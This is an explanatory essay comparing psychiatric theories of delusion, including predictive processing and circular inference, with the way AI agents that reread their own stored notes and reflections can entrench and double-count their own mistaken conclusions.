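# Delusions and self-reinforcing errors in AI agents that read their own outputs

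## What delusions are and how an AI agent comes to read its own outputs

A delusion is a belief that does not change in light of conflicting evidence. Delusions are a core symptom of psychotic disorders such as schizophrenia. Some people have a delusion with few other symptoms, which psychiatrists call delusional disorder. Psychiatrists have long studied how a delusion can shape a person's perception, memory and behaviour until each seems to confirm it.

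An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task over many steps, with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. The language model has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a given text. Many agents read back their earlier reasoning, notes and reviews of their own work. If one of those notes is wrong, the agent may act on it and then write further notes that assume it is true. Researchers disagree about whether "delusion" is a fair word for this.

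### Delusion: how it starts and why it stays

The DSM-5-TR, the current diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association, describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Suppose a widow in her seventies notices that her tea tastes bitter and comes to believe that the man next door is poisoning her. Her doctor finds no poison in her blood, and her daughter drinks from the same pot and stays well. She still believes he is poisoning her, and reasons that the tests must miss this poison and that her daughter must have had a clean cup. *Clinical Trajectory of Late‐Onset Delusional Disorder Toward Evolving Dementia With Lewy Bodies* cites a group of 55 patients with late-life delusional disorder, 87% of whom had persecutory delusions. These delusions commonly concern poisoning, harassment or conspiracy by neighbours, caregivers or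 institutions.

*I was trying to save the world*, a study of delusion-like ideas among Western meditators, points out that the definition is broad enough that it could include religious beliefs and conspiracy theories. The definition also doesn't require the belief to be false, though most people would expect it to. Sullivan-Bissett (2024) explains in *Delusion* that the previous edition of the manual had a second definition that did require falsehood, and that critics objected because a delusion might happen to be true. *When Delusion Becomes Reality* describes a patient who was certain for six years that their spouse was unfaithful, based on odd expenses and changes in routine. Parts of the belief later proved correct, but there were still grounds for the diagnosis because the patient had been far more certain than the evidence then available justified. The word "fixed" also has to be read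 loosely, since some philosophers argue that people with delusions can respond to evidence against them.

The widow's story raises the questions of how her belief formed and why it survived the blood test. The belief formed as she looked for something to explain a strange taste. Its survival is a question of maintenance. Lincoln, Romberg and colleagues (2026), in *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance*, found 74 published models relevant to maintenance, but only two that dealt with it specifically. They think this emphasis on formation is a mistake, or at least a gap. People arrive at wrong explanations all the time, and what sets a delusional belief apart is that the person sticks with it.

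What causes a delusion may differ from what maintains it. In the Capgras delusion, a person believes that an impostor has replaced someone close, often a spouse. Two-factor theories trace the idea to an impairment that disconnects face recognition from emotional response, so the person recognizes the spouse's face but doesn't have the usual feeling of familiarity. A second impairment, in how the person evaluates beliefs, then prevents them from rejecting the idea. One-factor theorists reply that the strange experience is the only abnormality needed to explain the delusion, and many cognitive models assume that the same habits of reasoning produce and preserve the belief.

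### Hallucination and confabulation

A hallucination is a sensory experience without a corresponding external stimulus. If the widow heard her neighbour whispering in an empty flat, she would be hallucinating, whether or not she built a belief on it. In confabulation, a person fills a gap in memory with a false recollection, without intending to deceive. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces the term to Korsakoff's descriptions of amnesic patients and notes that the false recollection often consists of real memories moved to the wrong time. If the widow remembered nothing of last Tuesday and someone asked her about it, she might describe a visit to her sister that took place ten years ago. She might describe something else if the question were worded differently, but her belief about the poison would remain.

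AI researchers use both words more loosely. "Hallucination" usually means fluent output that is false, such as a reference to an article that doesn't exist. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers from five leading conferences with "hallucination" in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Across the wider literature, the label also covers unfaithful summaries, faulty reasoning and even answers that express uncertainty. Of 24 authors who answered a survey, 23 agreed that researchers should separate confident error from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

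"Confabulation" began as the more careful alternative to "hallucination" and has since acquired several meanings. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026), de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues prefer it for language models because a text model perceives nothing, and find "hallucination" a better fit for speech-recognition systems that transcribe words nobody spoke. The US standards agency NIST also uses "confabulation" for false content that a system presents with confidence, according to law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024).

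Kim and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which a wrong answer is a confabulation only if the model never expresses doubt and no change to the question's wording, the instructions or the sampling settings produces the right answer. If some rewording does work, they call the error a semantic illusion, after the mistake people make when they answer "two" to the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) adds "memory confabulation", a false self-diagnosis that an agent stores and reuses. Of these meanings, only memory confabulation requires the error to last, which is the reason to compare it with delusion.

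### Expectation and evidence

Many recent theories of delusion draw on predictive processing, the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its model of the world when the predictions fail. Predictive processing is one of six families of explanation in the review by Lincoln and colleagues.

A traveller expects her suitcase to weigh about ten kilos. That expectation is the prior, what she believes before new evidence arrives. She puts the case on a scale and reads sixteen, which is the observation. The gap of six kilos is the prediction error. How far she changes her estimate depends on precision, the reliability she assigns to the prior and to the observation. If she weighed everything while packing and the scale is old with a sticky spring, she will change her estimate only a little. If she had only guessed and the scale is the one at the airport desk, she will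 move her estimate nearly all the way to sixteen. Formally, precision is the inverse of variance, so a scale whose readings scatter widely has low precision.

Precision is also an estimate, and it can be wrong. A traveller might trust a broken scale and give up a sound belief, or be so sure of her packing that she blames a good scale. According to the theory, the brain arranges such estimates in a hierarchy, from concrete features of the surroundings up to abstract beliefs, such as those about other people's intentions. The widow's bitter tea is a surprise near the bottom, and "My neighbour is poisoning me" is a belief near the top that would explain it. Once she holds that belief, it shapes how she expects the next cup to taste.

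### How a reflective agent works

A language model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Its output depends on its parameters, the numbers that training has set, and on its context, which is all the text it can read when it produces that output. What people call an agent's memory is usually more text. Surrounding software saves it in a memory store and puts it back into the context later. A reflective agent is an AI system that acts over many steps and reads back text it wrote earlier, and a typical cycle runs as follows:

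1. The agent reads its context: the task, recent events and any notes from the store.
2. It acts, for example by running a command.
3. It observes the result, perhaps an error message.
4. It writes a reflection, an account in words of what happened and why.
5. The software stores the reflection.
6. In a later step or session the agent retrieves it, and the reflection becomes part of the context for a new first step.

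Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, compresses the cycle into two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t,\; x_t,\; a_t,\; o_t,\; r_t)$$

In the first equation, the model $\pi_\theta$ chooses an action $a_t$ based on the current input $x_t$, what the reading operation $R$ retrieves from memory $M_t$, and its goals $g_t$. In the second, the updating operation $U$ produces the next memory from the current memory, the input, the action, the environment's feedback $o_t$ and any reward signal $r_t$. Memory therefore shapes the action, which in turn goes into the next memory. New outside information can enter the second equation only through $x_t$, $o_t$ and $r_t$. Du concludes that one bad write can pollute the memory for many steps.

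*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential early design. One model, the Actor, attempts the task. An Evaluator scores the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model turns the score and the record of the attempt into a few sentences of advice. The agent usually keeps one to three of these reflections in memory for the next attempt. The models' parameters don't change, so everything the agent learns is in the text.

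One of their examples comes from ALFWorld, a household simulation in which the agent reads descriptions of rooms and types commands. The task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first attempt, the agent picked up a mug from desk 1, which also had a lamp, and went to desk 2. The simulator's description of desk 2 didn't include a lamp. The agent wrote that it had found one anyway, tried twice to use it, got the reply "Nothing happens" both times, and failed. In its reflection, it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug and that the lamp was on desk 1. On its second attempt, it went to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded.

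The reflection probably helped because it included the lamp's location, which the agent had copied from a real observation. Shinn and colleagues present the episode as a lesson about planning, in which the reflection put the search in the right order, but in the transcript the successful attempt again took the mug first. The reflection stated the location and the doubtful theory about search order in the same tone, and nothing in the stored text marked which was fact.

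Commercial agents in 2026 carry such notes across sessions. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, writes notes for itself about the user's preferences, corrections it has received, the state of the project and where to find outside information. An index of these notes, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, loads at the start of every conversation, and the agent opens the longer files when it needs them. The notes stay until the user or the agent edits or deletes them. OpenAI's documentation page *Memories* describes an optional feature of its coding agent, Codex, that turns earlier conversations into memory files in the background and inserts them into later sessions.

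### What "belief" means here

A model's "beliefs" are what it treats as true in its statements and actions. Using the word doesn't imply that the model has experiences or understanding. In this sense, the agent in ALFWorld believed there was a lamp on desk 2, because it wrote that the lamp was there and then tried to use it.

What counts as a belief is not settled even for humans. Sullivan-Bissett names two features on which most researchers agree: people form and revise beliefs on evidence, and beliefs guide behaviour across contexts. Delusions fit the first feature badly and sometimes the second as well, so some philosophers deny that delusions are beliefs. In models, the bigger problem is consistency across contexts, because rewording a question can change the answer. The labels that Kim and colleagues assign to a model's errors stabilise only after about ten paraphrases of a question.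 Their test measures which facts a model can produce, not which facts it acts on, but the result is still a good reason not to infer a belief from a single reply.

Some of what an agent treats as true comes from its parameters, and some comes from notes in its store. If someone deletes a note, the agent may lose the belief that came from it.

### The closed loop

A closed loop is a process whose output returns as part of its own later input, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. Agents contain loops of several lengths. Within a single reply, a model reads the words it has just produced. In Reflexion, the loop runs from one attempt to the next, and a coding agent's memory files can extend it over weeks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes another loop, in which a stored rule guides an agent's actions and the records of those actions are used to write new rules.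 The paper warns of "error reproduction", in which an old mistake reappears in a newly written rule.

Such a loop is not harmful in itself. In an invented example, a company's nightly data export keeps failing because a disk is full. On Monday an agent investigates and writes a note that wrongly blames the server's time zone setting. On Tuesday the agent reads the note, changes the time zone and runs the export as a test. The export fails with the same error, so the agent crosses out the note and looks for another cause. Reading its own note led the agent to test a mistaken explanation and reject it.

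Now suppose that the agent can't run the export on Tuesday. It reads the note, drafts a repair plan based on the time zone, and records that the cause is known. On Wednesday it finds two entries that agree. It has learned nothing about the server since Monday, yet the time zone now looks better established as the cause. The agent rereads the same note in both versions, but in the first it gets a result from outside itself before it writes anything more.

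Designers of memory systems try to build that moment in. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, places an evaluation of outcomes between acting and updating, which can lead the agent to delete an entry. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a guide for developers, recommends that an agent mark a feature as complete only after an end-to-end check confirms that it works, so that the log is reliable in later sessions.

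An experiment by Shinn and colleagues gives some idea of what happens when the check is missing. They gave GPT-4 fifty hard programming problems in Rust. It solved 60% without any loop, 68% when it wrote tests, ran them and reflected on the failures, and 52% when it reflected without tests. Shinn and colleagues suggest that, without tests, the agent could not tell whether its program was already correct, and so kept making harmful edits. Each difference from the 60% baseline is only four problems, so the results are suggestive at most.

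The model also wrote the tests in that experiment, although a real compiler ran them, and their quality affected the results. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, 1.4% of the programs that passed the model's tests were wrong, and Reflexion raised the success rate from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, another Python set, 16.3% of the passing programs were wrong, and Reflexion did slightly worse than the same model without it.

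## How the weighting of evidence can produce and protect a delusion

Predictive-processing theories have a formula for how much an observation, such as the widow's blood test, should change a prior belief. The formula explains fairly well how a delusion might begin, but researchers disagree about whether it can also explain why the delusion lasts.

### The formula

If the uncertainty in both the prior and the observation follows a bell curve, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives

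$$\mu_{\text{post}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{prior}}\,\mu_{\text{prior}} + \pi_{\text{data}}\,x}{\pi_{\text{prior}} + \pi_{\text{data}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{prior}}$ is the estimate before the observation, $x$ is the observation, $\mu_{\text{post}}$ is the estimate afterwards (the posterior mean), and each $\pi$ is a precision. Sterzer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis*, rearrange the formula to bring out the prediction error:

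$$\mu_{\text{post}} = \mu_{\text{prior}} + \frac{\pi_{\text{data}}}{\pi_{\text{prior}} + \pi_{\text{data}}}\,(x - \mu_{\text{prior}})$$

The new estimate is the old one plus a fraction of the prediction error, and the fraction is the observation's share of the total precision.

Suppose the widow rates her neighbour on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 10 (trying to kill her). She starts at 0, and one bitter cup of tea, taken at face value, points to 10. If her prior has a precision of 4 and the taste has a precision of 1, her new estimate is (4 × 0 + 1 × 10) / 5 = 2, and she is slightly uneasy. If the precisions are swapped, the same taste moves her estimate to (1 × 0 + 4 × 10) / 5 = 8, and she is nearly convinced.

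The precision of the new estimate is the sum of the two, here 5. If the doctor's test then comes back clean, that is an observation of 0 with a precision of, say, 4. The widow's estimate falls from 8 to 4.4, as it might for someone getting over a fright. If something had raised the precision of her belief to 76, the same test would lower her estimate only to 7.6.

| Estimate before | Its precision | Observation | Its precision | Estimate after |
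|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 76 | 0 | 4 | 7.6 |

A belief with a precision of 76 can still change. Nineteen clean tests would bring the widow down to 4, provided each one was new evidence rather than a repeat. At a precision of 5, two tests are more than enough. So if a delusion survives years of contrary evidence, the theory has to explain either how the belief became so precise or why the contrary observations count for so little.

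### Weak priors and the start of a delusion

Psychosis begins with the second row of the table, according to what Sterzer and colleagues call the canonical account. The brain assigns too little precision to its priors, too much to its sensory data, or both. Ordinary noise then produces large prediction errors, and each seems to need an explanation. This matches what many people describe in the period before a first episode, when coincidences seem meaningful and the world feels different. A delusion would be the idea that finally explains these experiences. The person may be reasoning correctly from the wrong weights.

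Several laboratory findings fit this account. People with psychosis tend to resist visual illusions that depend on prior expectations. They are also worse at following a smoothly moving target with their eyes, but better at tracking unpredictable changes in its motion. *Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis* (Corlett, Honey and Fletcher, 2016) describes brain scans of patients in a first episode of psychosis. In a region at the right front of the brain, their responses to prediction errors resembled those of healthy volunteers who had taken ketamine, a drug that can briefly produce psychosis-like experiences. Patients with more abnormal responses had more severe delusions. The ketamine studies are better evidence of cause because the experimenters gave the drug, but they only concern the earliest stage of psychosis, not delusions that last for years.

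### Why doesn't the delusion go the same way?

If weak priors make it easy to give up old beliefs, they should also make it easy to give up a delusion. Corlett and colleagues, who proposed an early version of the account in 2007, conceded this in 2016. They wrote that a model in which people update too readily was "inherently failing to explain" why the new beliefs are so tenacious. A general inability to learn doesn't explain this either, because people with delusions can often learn other new things.

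Sterzer and colleagues propose that in people with delusions, priors close to the senses are weak, and the brain compensates by relying more on abstract priors near the top of the hierarchy. A strong high-level belief then shapes perception so that it fits the belief. This might also explain why so many delusions are about other people. Nobody can observe another person's intentions directly, and a smile or a glance is ambiguous enough that a strong prior can determine how it is interpreted.

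Other replies in Lincoln and colleagues' review rely on time. Diaconescu and colleagues separate a formation phase, in which the person's model of the world is uncertain, from a consolidation phase, in which the adopted belief has a strong influence. Clinicians do see something like this, since delusions are often still malleable in early psychosis and fixed in chronic illness. In terms of the table, the precision has gone from 5 to 76, but distinguishing two phases doesn't explain what raised the precision. Ashinoff and colleagues propose that overweighted high-level priors create a primacy bias, in which early interpretations dominate whatever comes later.

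Fineberg and Corlett suggest that the delusion is protective because it keeps uncertainty from escalating while the faulty prediction errors continue. *The Ethics of Delusional Belief* describes a similar view held by Mishara and Corlett. When the delusion forms, the overwhelming anxiety stops and normal habits of learning resume. Each new prediction error then reinforces the delusion, because the delusion explains it. *Are clinical delusions adaptive?* discusses McKay and Dennett's comparison with a shear pin, a metal pin in a boat's drive train that breaks when the propeller hits a log and so saves the engine.

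Delusions often make people miserable and lead them to lose relationships and jobs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that delusions protect them. Corlett and colleagues reply that a frightening certainty may be easier to bear than an unexplained fear. They also suggest that arguing with someone about their delusion could entrench it. Recalling a memory can make it briefly changeable before the brain stores it again, and when prediction errors are faulty, this process may strengthen the memory. Lincoln and colleagues are doubtful, because the conditions under which recall has this effect remain unclear, and some researchers think recall can help a learned fear fade.

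### A model of sudden conviction

Harding, Wolpe and colleagues (2024), in *A new predictive coding model for a more comprehensive account of delusions*, think the earlier replies fail to explain how suddenly a delusion can form. Some patients search for an explanation for weeks and then have one all at once, as a revelation. A process of small corrections does not easily explain this. They also worry that a framework with so many adjustable priors can accommodate any finding.

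Harding and colleagues draw on hybrid predictive coding, a general model of inference that combines a fast process with a slow one. The fast process, amortised inference, uses a learned mapping from inputs to conclusions to make a first guess. The slow process then refines that guess by reducing prediction error step by step. They illustrate the first guess with a puzzle: if 2*x* = 20, what is *x*? Most people immediately say 10. Zero is also possible, because replacing the *x* with the digit 0 gives 20 = 20. Hardly anyone thinks of it, because they have already assumed in their first guess that the puzzle is algebra.

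The fast process learns from the slow process's conclusions, which could let a delusion take hold. Suppose a man makes a mistake in a presentation and sees a colleague smile. The smile could be friendly or gloating. If the slow process settles on "gloating", it may stay there, since that reading already explains the smile and no small adjustment improves on it. Mathematicians call this a local minimum. Harding and colleagues compare it to a pit in a hillside that someone walking downhill in the dark mistakes for the valley floor. The fast process then adjusts towards "gloating", so the next smile starts out closer to that reading and the slow process has less to correct. After some weeks, the man sees his colleague as hostile without having to infer it.

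This is a closed loop, since the conclusion of one inference becomes the starting point of the next. It doesn't require any fault in the slow process, though weak priors make the loop worse because past experience is then less able to overrule a bad first guess. The proposal explains the suddenness and the sense of certainty better than its predecessors, but it is the least tested of them. Harding and colleagues call it preliminary and conceptual, and nobody had built a formal model of delusions based on it when they wrote.

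### What the experiments found

The claim about low and high levels is the easiest to test. Haarsma, Knolle and colleagues (2020), in *Influence of Prior Beliefs on Perception in Early Psychosis*, tested it on 91 people: 30 in a first episode of psychosis, 29 with milder symptoms that put them at risk of one, and 32 healthy controls. Participants heard a blend of the syllables "ba" and "da" and reported which was stronger. After each answer, the computer shifted the blend towards the other syllable, until the participant could barely tell the two apart.

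In one task, a man's face on the screen mouthed "ba" or "da" during the sound. The lip movements served as a low-level, perceptual prior. Their effect was measured by how far they moved the point of balance, on a scale where 1 is the whole distance between the two syllables. In the other task, participants first learned that the written letters BA or DA predicted the sound, and this expectation served as the high-level, cognitive prior.

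The lips moved the balance point by 0.28 in the at-risk group, 0.37 in the controls and 0.44 in the first-episode group. Only the difference between the two patient groups was statistically significant (p = 0.005). The letters had a much smaller effect, about 0.07 on average across all participants, but it was stronger in the first-episode group than in either of the others (p = 0.037 for each comparison).

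The patients who had developed delusions relied more on the high-level (cognitive) prior, as Sterzer and colleagues would expect, but their low-level (perceptual) priors weren't weak. If any group had weak perceptual priors, it was the people who didn't yet have psychosis. Haarsma and colleagues suggest that perceptual priors weaken first, then recover as cognitive priors grow stronger to compensate. Within the first-episode group, patients with weaker perceptual priors did have more delusional ideas, which fits this sequence. But the study compared different people at one point in time, and 17 of the 30 first-episode patients were on antipsychotic medication, against three of the 29 people at risk. The method also can't distinguish a strong prior from poor hearing of the syllables, since either would give the prior more influence.

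Earlier results are inconclusive. In one study of mainly middle-aged men with chronic schizophrenia, lip movements had less influence on speech perception than in controls, and the least in those who had been ill longest. Illness stage or age might explain this. Schmack and colleagues found weak perceptual priors and strong cognitive priors in healthy people prone to delusional ideas, but did not find this pattern in a later study of schizophrenia. *No common factor for illusory percepts* reports neither of the relationships that Schmack and colleagues found in healthy people, though it measured perceptual stability differently.

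Tarasi and Romei (2026), in *Predictive Inference Alterations in Psychosis Proneness Show Task‐Dependent Signatures*, asked 80 healthy adults to detect a faint target and another 62 to judge a cloud of moving dots. A cue beforehand showed which answer was more likely, and informative cues were right 70% of the time. In both tasks, people with more psychosis-like experiences gave less weight to what they saw and more to the cue. Under the canonical account, we would expect the opposite. The result could support the hierarchical version if an explicit cue counts as a high-level prior, but researchers have no agreed way to assign a prior to a level. Haarsma and colleagues admit that one research group may call cognitive what another calls perceptual. Until researchers agree, they can too easily make the theory fit a result by choosing the prior's level afterward.

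Murphy, Krkovic and colleagues (2024) found some support for a primacy bias in *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal*. They asked 90 people from the general population to imagine two footballers with poor aim, each kicking at a different goal. Up to ten balls appeared one after another, 0.4 seconds apart, and participants said who had kicked the last one. After each kick there was a 10% chance that the players had swapped, so late balls deserved more weight than early ones, and participants on average did give them more. The 18 people most prone to psychotic experiences gave less weight to the ninth and tenth balls than the 18 least prone, with no significant difference at the other positions. This is a weaker preference for late evidence, which isn't quite the same as a preference for early evidence. The sequences also lasted only about four seconds, so they are weak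 evidence about beliefs that last for years.

### Objections to the theory

Parrott (2019), in *Delusional Predictions and Explanations*, accepts that faulty weighting could make someone lose an obvious belief, such as "this is my mother". But faulty weighting doesn't explain why the person then believes that she is an impostor. Parrott compares this to someone who always takes holidays in Spain and this year goes to Greece. High prices in Spain explain why the person didn't go there, but not why they chose Greece over Italy or staying at home. Likewise, a person whose mother no longer feels familiar could conclude that she has changed her appearance or that something is wrong with their own brain, or could suspend judgement.

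Bayesian models of the Capgras delusion avoid this problem by giving the impostor idea a prior probability from the start. McKay showed that a prior as small as 0.00027 is enough if the person also has a bias towards whatever best explains the experience. Parrott replies that someone still has to explain where that number comes from, and how the idea became a candidate at all. Most people would never consider it. Corlett and colleagues say that the content comes from a person's own knowledge, fears and culture, but Parrott thinks this only restates the question. Harding and colleagues explain a little more by suggesting that trauma may shape the first guesses a person draws on. The objection is weaker in the widow's case, because neighbours do sometimes poison people.

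Parrott also points out that leading theorists disagree about whether the brain gives sensory evidence too little weight or too much. Hohwy argues that the brain expects its senses to be noisy and ignores their corrections, so beliefs drift away from the world. Clark thinks it gives too much weight to prediction errors and adopts ever stranger ideas to explain them. Parrott counts this flexibility as a strength, since different delusions may have different causes. That seems right only if researchers can predict which fault goes with which delusion.

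Lincoln and colleagues ask why a brain that misjudges precision would do so only at certain levels of the hierarchy, and even in opposite directions at different levels. They also ask why the person does not end up with a much wider range of false beliefs. Sterzer and colleagues note that the brain may control precision partly independently at each level and for each sense. That makes a selective fault possible, but it doesn't give a reason to expect one.

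Their other objection is that the Capgras delusion comes back even after some people briefly gain insight and recognise that the belief is false. If high-level beliefs shape perception, this recognition should make the spouse feel familiar again, and the delusion should fade. A defender could say that the emotional response to the face is still missing, which keeps producing the same prediction error. This is plausible, but it means that a strong high-level prior doesn't keep the delusion going, or at least not on its own.

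### What could count as precision in a language model

A language model has no single quantity that corresponds to precision. Its confidence can be measured in several ways, and the results may disagree. The most obvious measure is the probability it gives to each possible next word, since a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer looks more certain than one that spreads it over several. This probability reflects doubt about the phrasing as well as doubt about the facts. Other measures are the confidence the model states in words and whether its answer stays the same when the question is reworded.

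Perhaps the most useful measure is how far new evidence changes the agent's estimate. Suppose an agent's notes put a software build at 40 minutes, and the latest log shows 60. If the agent now plans for 45, its estimate has moved a quarter of the way to the log's figure, which means it treated the note as three times as precise as the log. As in the syllable experiment, this gives only a ratio, so it doesn't show whether the agent trusts the note too much or the log too little.

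The mapping is loose. Many of an agent's beliefs, such as "the time zone setting is wrong", aren't estimates on a scale, so they have no variance to invert. In the formula, precision is also a term in a calculation that the brain supposedly performs. A language model may have no such term, and the weight it gives to a note could change with the note's wording or place in the context. Prediction errors also differ, since they change a model's parameters during training, but when the model is working as an agent, a surprising result can usually affect later steps only as text.

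The fast process that Harding and colleagues describe is a closer match to a trained network in one respect, because both map an input to an output in a single pass. But their model is of the brain, and in it the fast process keeps learning from each conclusion. In an agent with fixed parameters, a stored note can have a similar effect because the next session starts from it.

Notes also tend to lose the precision of what they record. In the failing export example, the agent might have had only a weak suspicion on Monday that the time zone was to blame. If it wrote "Cause: time zone setting", it saved its estimate but not its uncertainty. On Tuesday it has to judge from that line alone how much weight to give the note.

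## Counting the same evidence more than once

Bayes' rule adds the precision of each observation to the total, which is correct only if the observation is new. Suppose the widow tastes one bitter cup of tea and her brain counts it nineteen times. A single count took her rating of her neighbour from 0 to 8, with a precision of 5. Nineteen counts take it to 9.9, with a precision of 77. Her belief would then be precise enough to survive a clean blood test. Reasoning like this, in which a message returns to its source and is counted again as new evidence, is called circular inference.

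### One note read ten times

For a yes-or-no belief, the arithmetic uses log-odds instead of precision, which applies to estimates on a scale. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. An even chance has log-odds of 0. Under Bayes' rule, each independent piece of evidence adds its own log-odds to the belief.

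Suppose the agent that blamed a failed data export on the server's time zone starts from an even chance that the time zone is the cause, and that its notes are right 60% of the time. The first note adds ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, to the log odds, so the agent should be 60% confident. Over the next few days it repeats the claim in a plan, some status updates and a summary, until its context contains ten mentions. If it treats them as ten independent reports, it adds 0.405 ten times and reaches log odds of 4.05, or about 98% confidence.

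| Times the note counts | Log-odds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.405 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 69% |
| 3 | 1.22 | 77% |
| 5 | 2.03 | 88% |
| 10 | 4.05 | 98% |

If ten engineers had each examined the server separately and blamed the time zone, 98% would be about right, but the agent has only its own note from Monday. Counting that note repeatedly also makes later corrections less effective. Suppose a test that is 90% reliable now points away from the time zone, which subtracts 2.20 from the log-odds. An agent that counted its note once drops to 14% and looks for another cause, while an agent that counted it ten times is still 86% sure that the time zone is to blame.

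This is how much harm complete double counting would do. A language model may not add up evidence like this. It might discount repeated text, or repetition might affect it for reasons that have little to do with evidence.

### How a brain could count its own messages

Renaud Jardri and Sophie Denève proposed circular inference in 2013 as an explanation of schizophrenia. The idea depends on the brain sending signals both up and down its hierarchy. *A functional theory of bistable perception based on dynamical circular inference* (Leptourgos, Bouttier and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see as a cube from above or from below. Suppose activity in a higher area begins to favour "from above". The signal it sends down changes how the lower area responds to the lines, and that altered response travels back up. The returning signal carries no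 new information, but it could have the same effect as more evidence from the eyes.

According to the theory, the brain normally prevents this with inhibitory neurons, which reduce the activity of other neurons and cancel the redundant part of a signal. If inhibition is too weak, some of the returning signal gets through and the brain counts it again.

A descending loop, which Jardri and Denève's group sums up as seeing what we expect, starts from a prior belief. The widow already suspects her neighbour, so the tea tastes more bitter to her, and she counts the bitterness as fresh evidence against him. An ascending loop, which the group sums up as expecting what we see, starts from the senses. The bitter taste suggests poison, and she then treats that idea as something she knew before she drank.

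The two loops behave differently over time. In the model that Leptourgos and colleagues built, the log-odds $L$ of "from above" change according to

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = -\Phi(L) + aL + wS$$

where $S$ is the noisy input from the eyes and $\Phi(L)$ pulls the belief back to its usual level. Descending loops increase $a$, which pushes the belief further in whatever direction it already leans. Ascending loops increase $w$, the weight on the input, so they matter only while there is something to see. When Leptourgos and colleagues simulated a drawing that favoured neither view, strong descending loops produced a confident interpretation that held for a while and then flipped to the other. People see the cube flip in much the same way. Delusions generally don't flip, so this model explains strong confidence better than it explains permanence.

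### The fishing task

Jardri, Duverne and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia*, looked for signs of these loops in 25 patients with schizophrenia and 25 healthy controls. On each of 240 trials, participants saw two baskets for one second. The sizes of the baskets showed how much a fisher preferred each of two lakes, and this preference served as the prior. Participants then saw the fisher holding a red fish, along with the two lakes. Each lake had 50 fish, with red and black in opposite proportions, so if 60% of the fish in the right lake were red, 40% of those in the left lake were. Participants clicked on a curved scale to show how sure they were that the red fish came from one lake or the other.

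Jardri and colleagues compared three models of the answers. In simple Bayes, a participant adds the log-odds from the fish, $L_s$, to the log-odds from the baskets, $L_p$, to reach a confidence $L_c$:

$$L_c = L_s + L_p$$

Weighted Bayes allows for a participant who doesn't fully trust one of the sources:

$$L_c = F(L_s, w_s) + F(L_p, w_p)$$

$$F(L, w) = \ln\frac{w e^{L} + 1 - w}{(1-w)e^{L} + w}$$

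The weight $w$ runs from 0.5, where the source has no effect, to 1, where the participant trusts it completely and $F$ leaves $L$ unchanged. A source can therefore never count for more than its full value, and a weight of 0.8 limits it to log-odds of about 1.4, however extreme the evidence.

The circular inference model allows exactly that. It adds a term $I$, made of evidence that has gone round the loop:

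$$L_c = F(L_s + I, w_s) + F(L_p + I, w_p)$$

$$I = F(\alpha_s L_s, w_s) + F(\alpha_p L_p, w_p)$$

Here $\alpha_s$ is the strength of the ascending loops, which repeat the evidence from the fish, and $\alpha_p$ is the strength of the descending loops, which repeat the prior. Because $I$ appears in both halves of the first equation, each source also contaminates the other. With complete trust in both sources, the equations reduce to

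$$L_c = (1 + 2\alpha_s)L_s + (1 + 2\alpha_p)L_p$$

If $\alpha_s$ is 1, the evidence from the fish counts three times. A lake with 60% red fish then produces 77% confidence, as three copies of the agent's note would.

A yes-or-no question can separate over-counting from excessive trust, whereas on a continuous scale, such as the widow's rating, a repeated observation may look just like a precise one. In the fishing task, even complete trust can't make a small change in the fish produce a larger change in log-odds, but the patients' answers showed such jumps when the two lakes were nearly alike.

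Jardri and colleagues compared the models using a score called BIC, which penalises both poor fit and extra adjustable parameters, so lower is better. Across all participants, circular inference scored 1,220, weighted Bayes 5,293 and simple Bayes 8,464. Circular inference also had the lowest score among the controls alone, though by a much smaller margin (−4,730 against −4,313 for weighted Bayes), which suggests that healthy people over-count evidence a little too.

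The patients had much stronger ascending loops than the controls, but their descending loops were no stronger on average. They also gave the baskets less weight. Memory may partly explain this, since the baskets had disappeared by the time participants answered, and people with poorer working memory gave them less weight. Working memory was not related to the strength of either loop.

Among the patients, stronger ascending loops correlated with more severe delusions (r = 0.61) and hallucinations (r = 0.47). Stronger descending loops correlated with more severe negative symptoms (r = 0.51), which include emotional withdrawal and lack of spontaneity. Disorganised thinking correlated with both types of loop. This division of symptoms needs replication, because it rests on many correlations from only 25 patients and several only just reached significance.

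### Why doesn't the blood test count several times too?

The link between delusions and ascending loops is hard to reconcile with theories that blame strong high-level priors. Jardri and colleagues conclude that psychotic symptoms come from over-counted sensory evidence, not from dominant prior beliefs. Haarsma and colleagues, by contrast, found that patients in a first episode of psychosis relied more on a learned expectation. The two studies used very different tasks, and neither shows how people respond to evidence against a belief they have held for years.

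It is also hard to explain why a delusion lasts using ascending loops, because someone who over-counts whatever comes in should over-count contrary evidence too. The widow might count her bitter tea five times, but she might also count her clean blood test five times.

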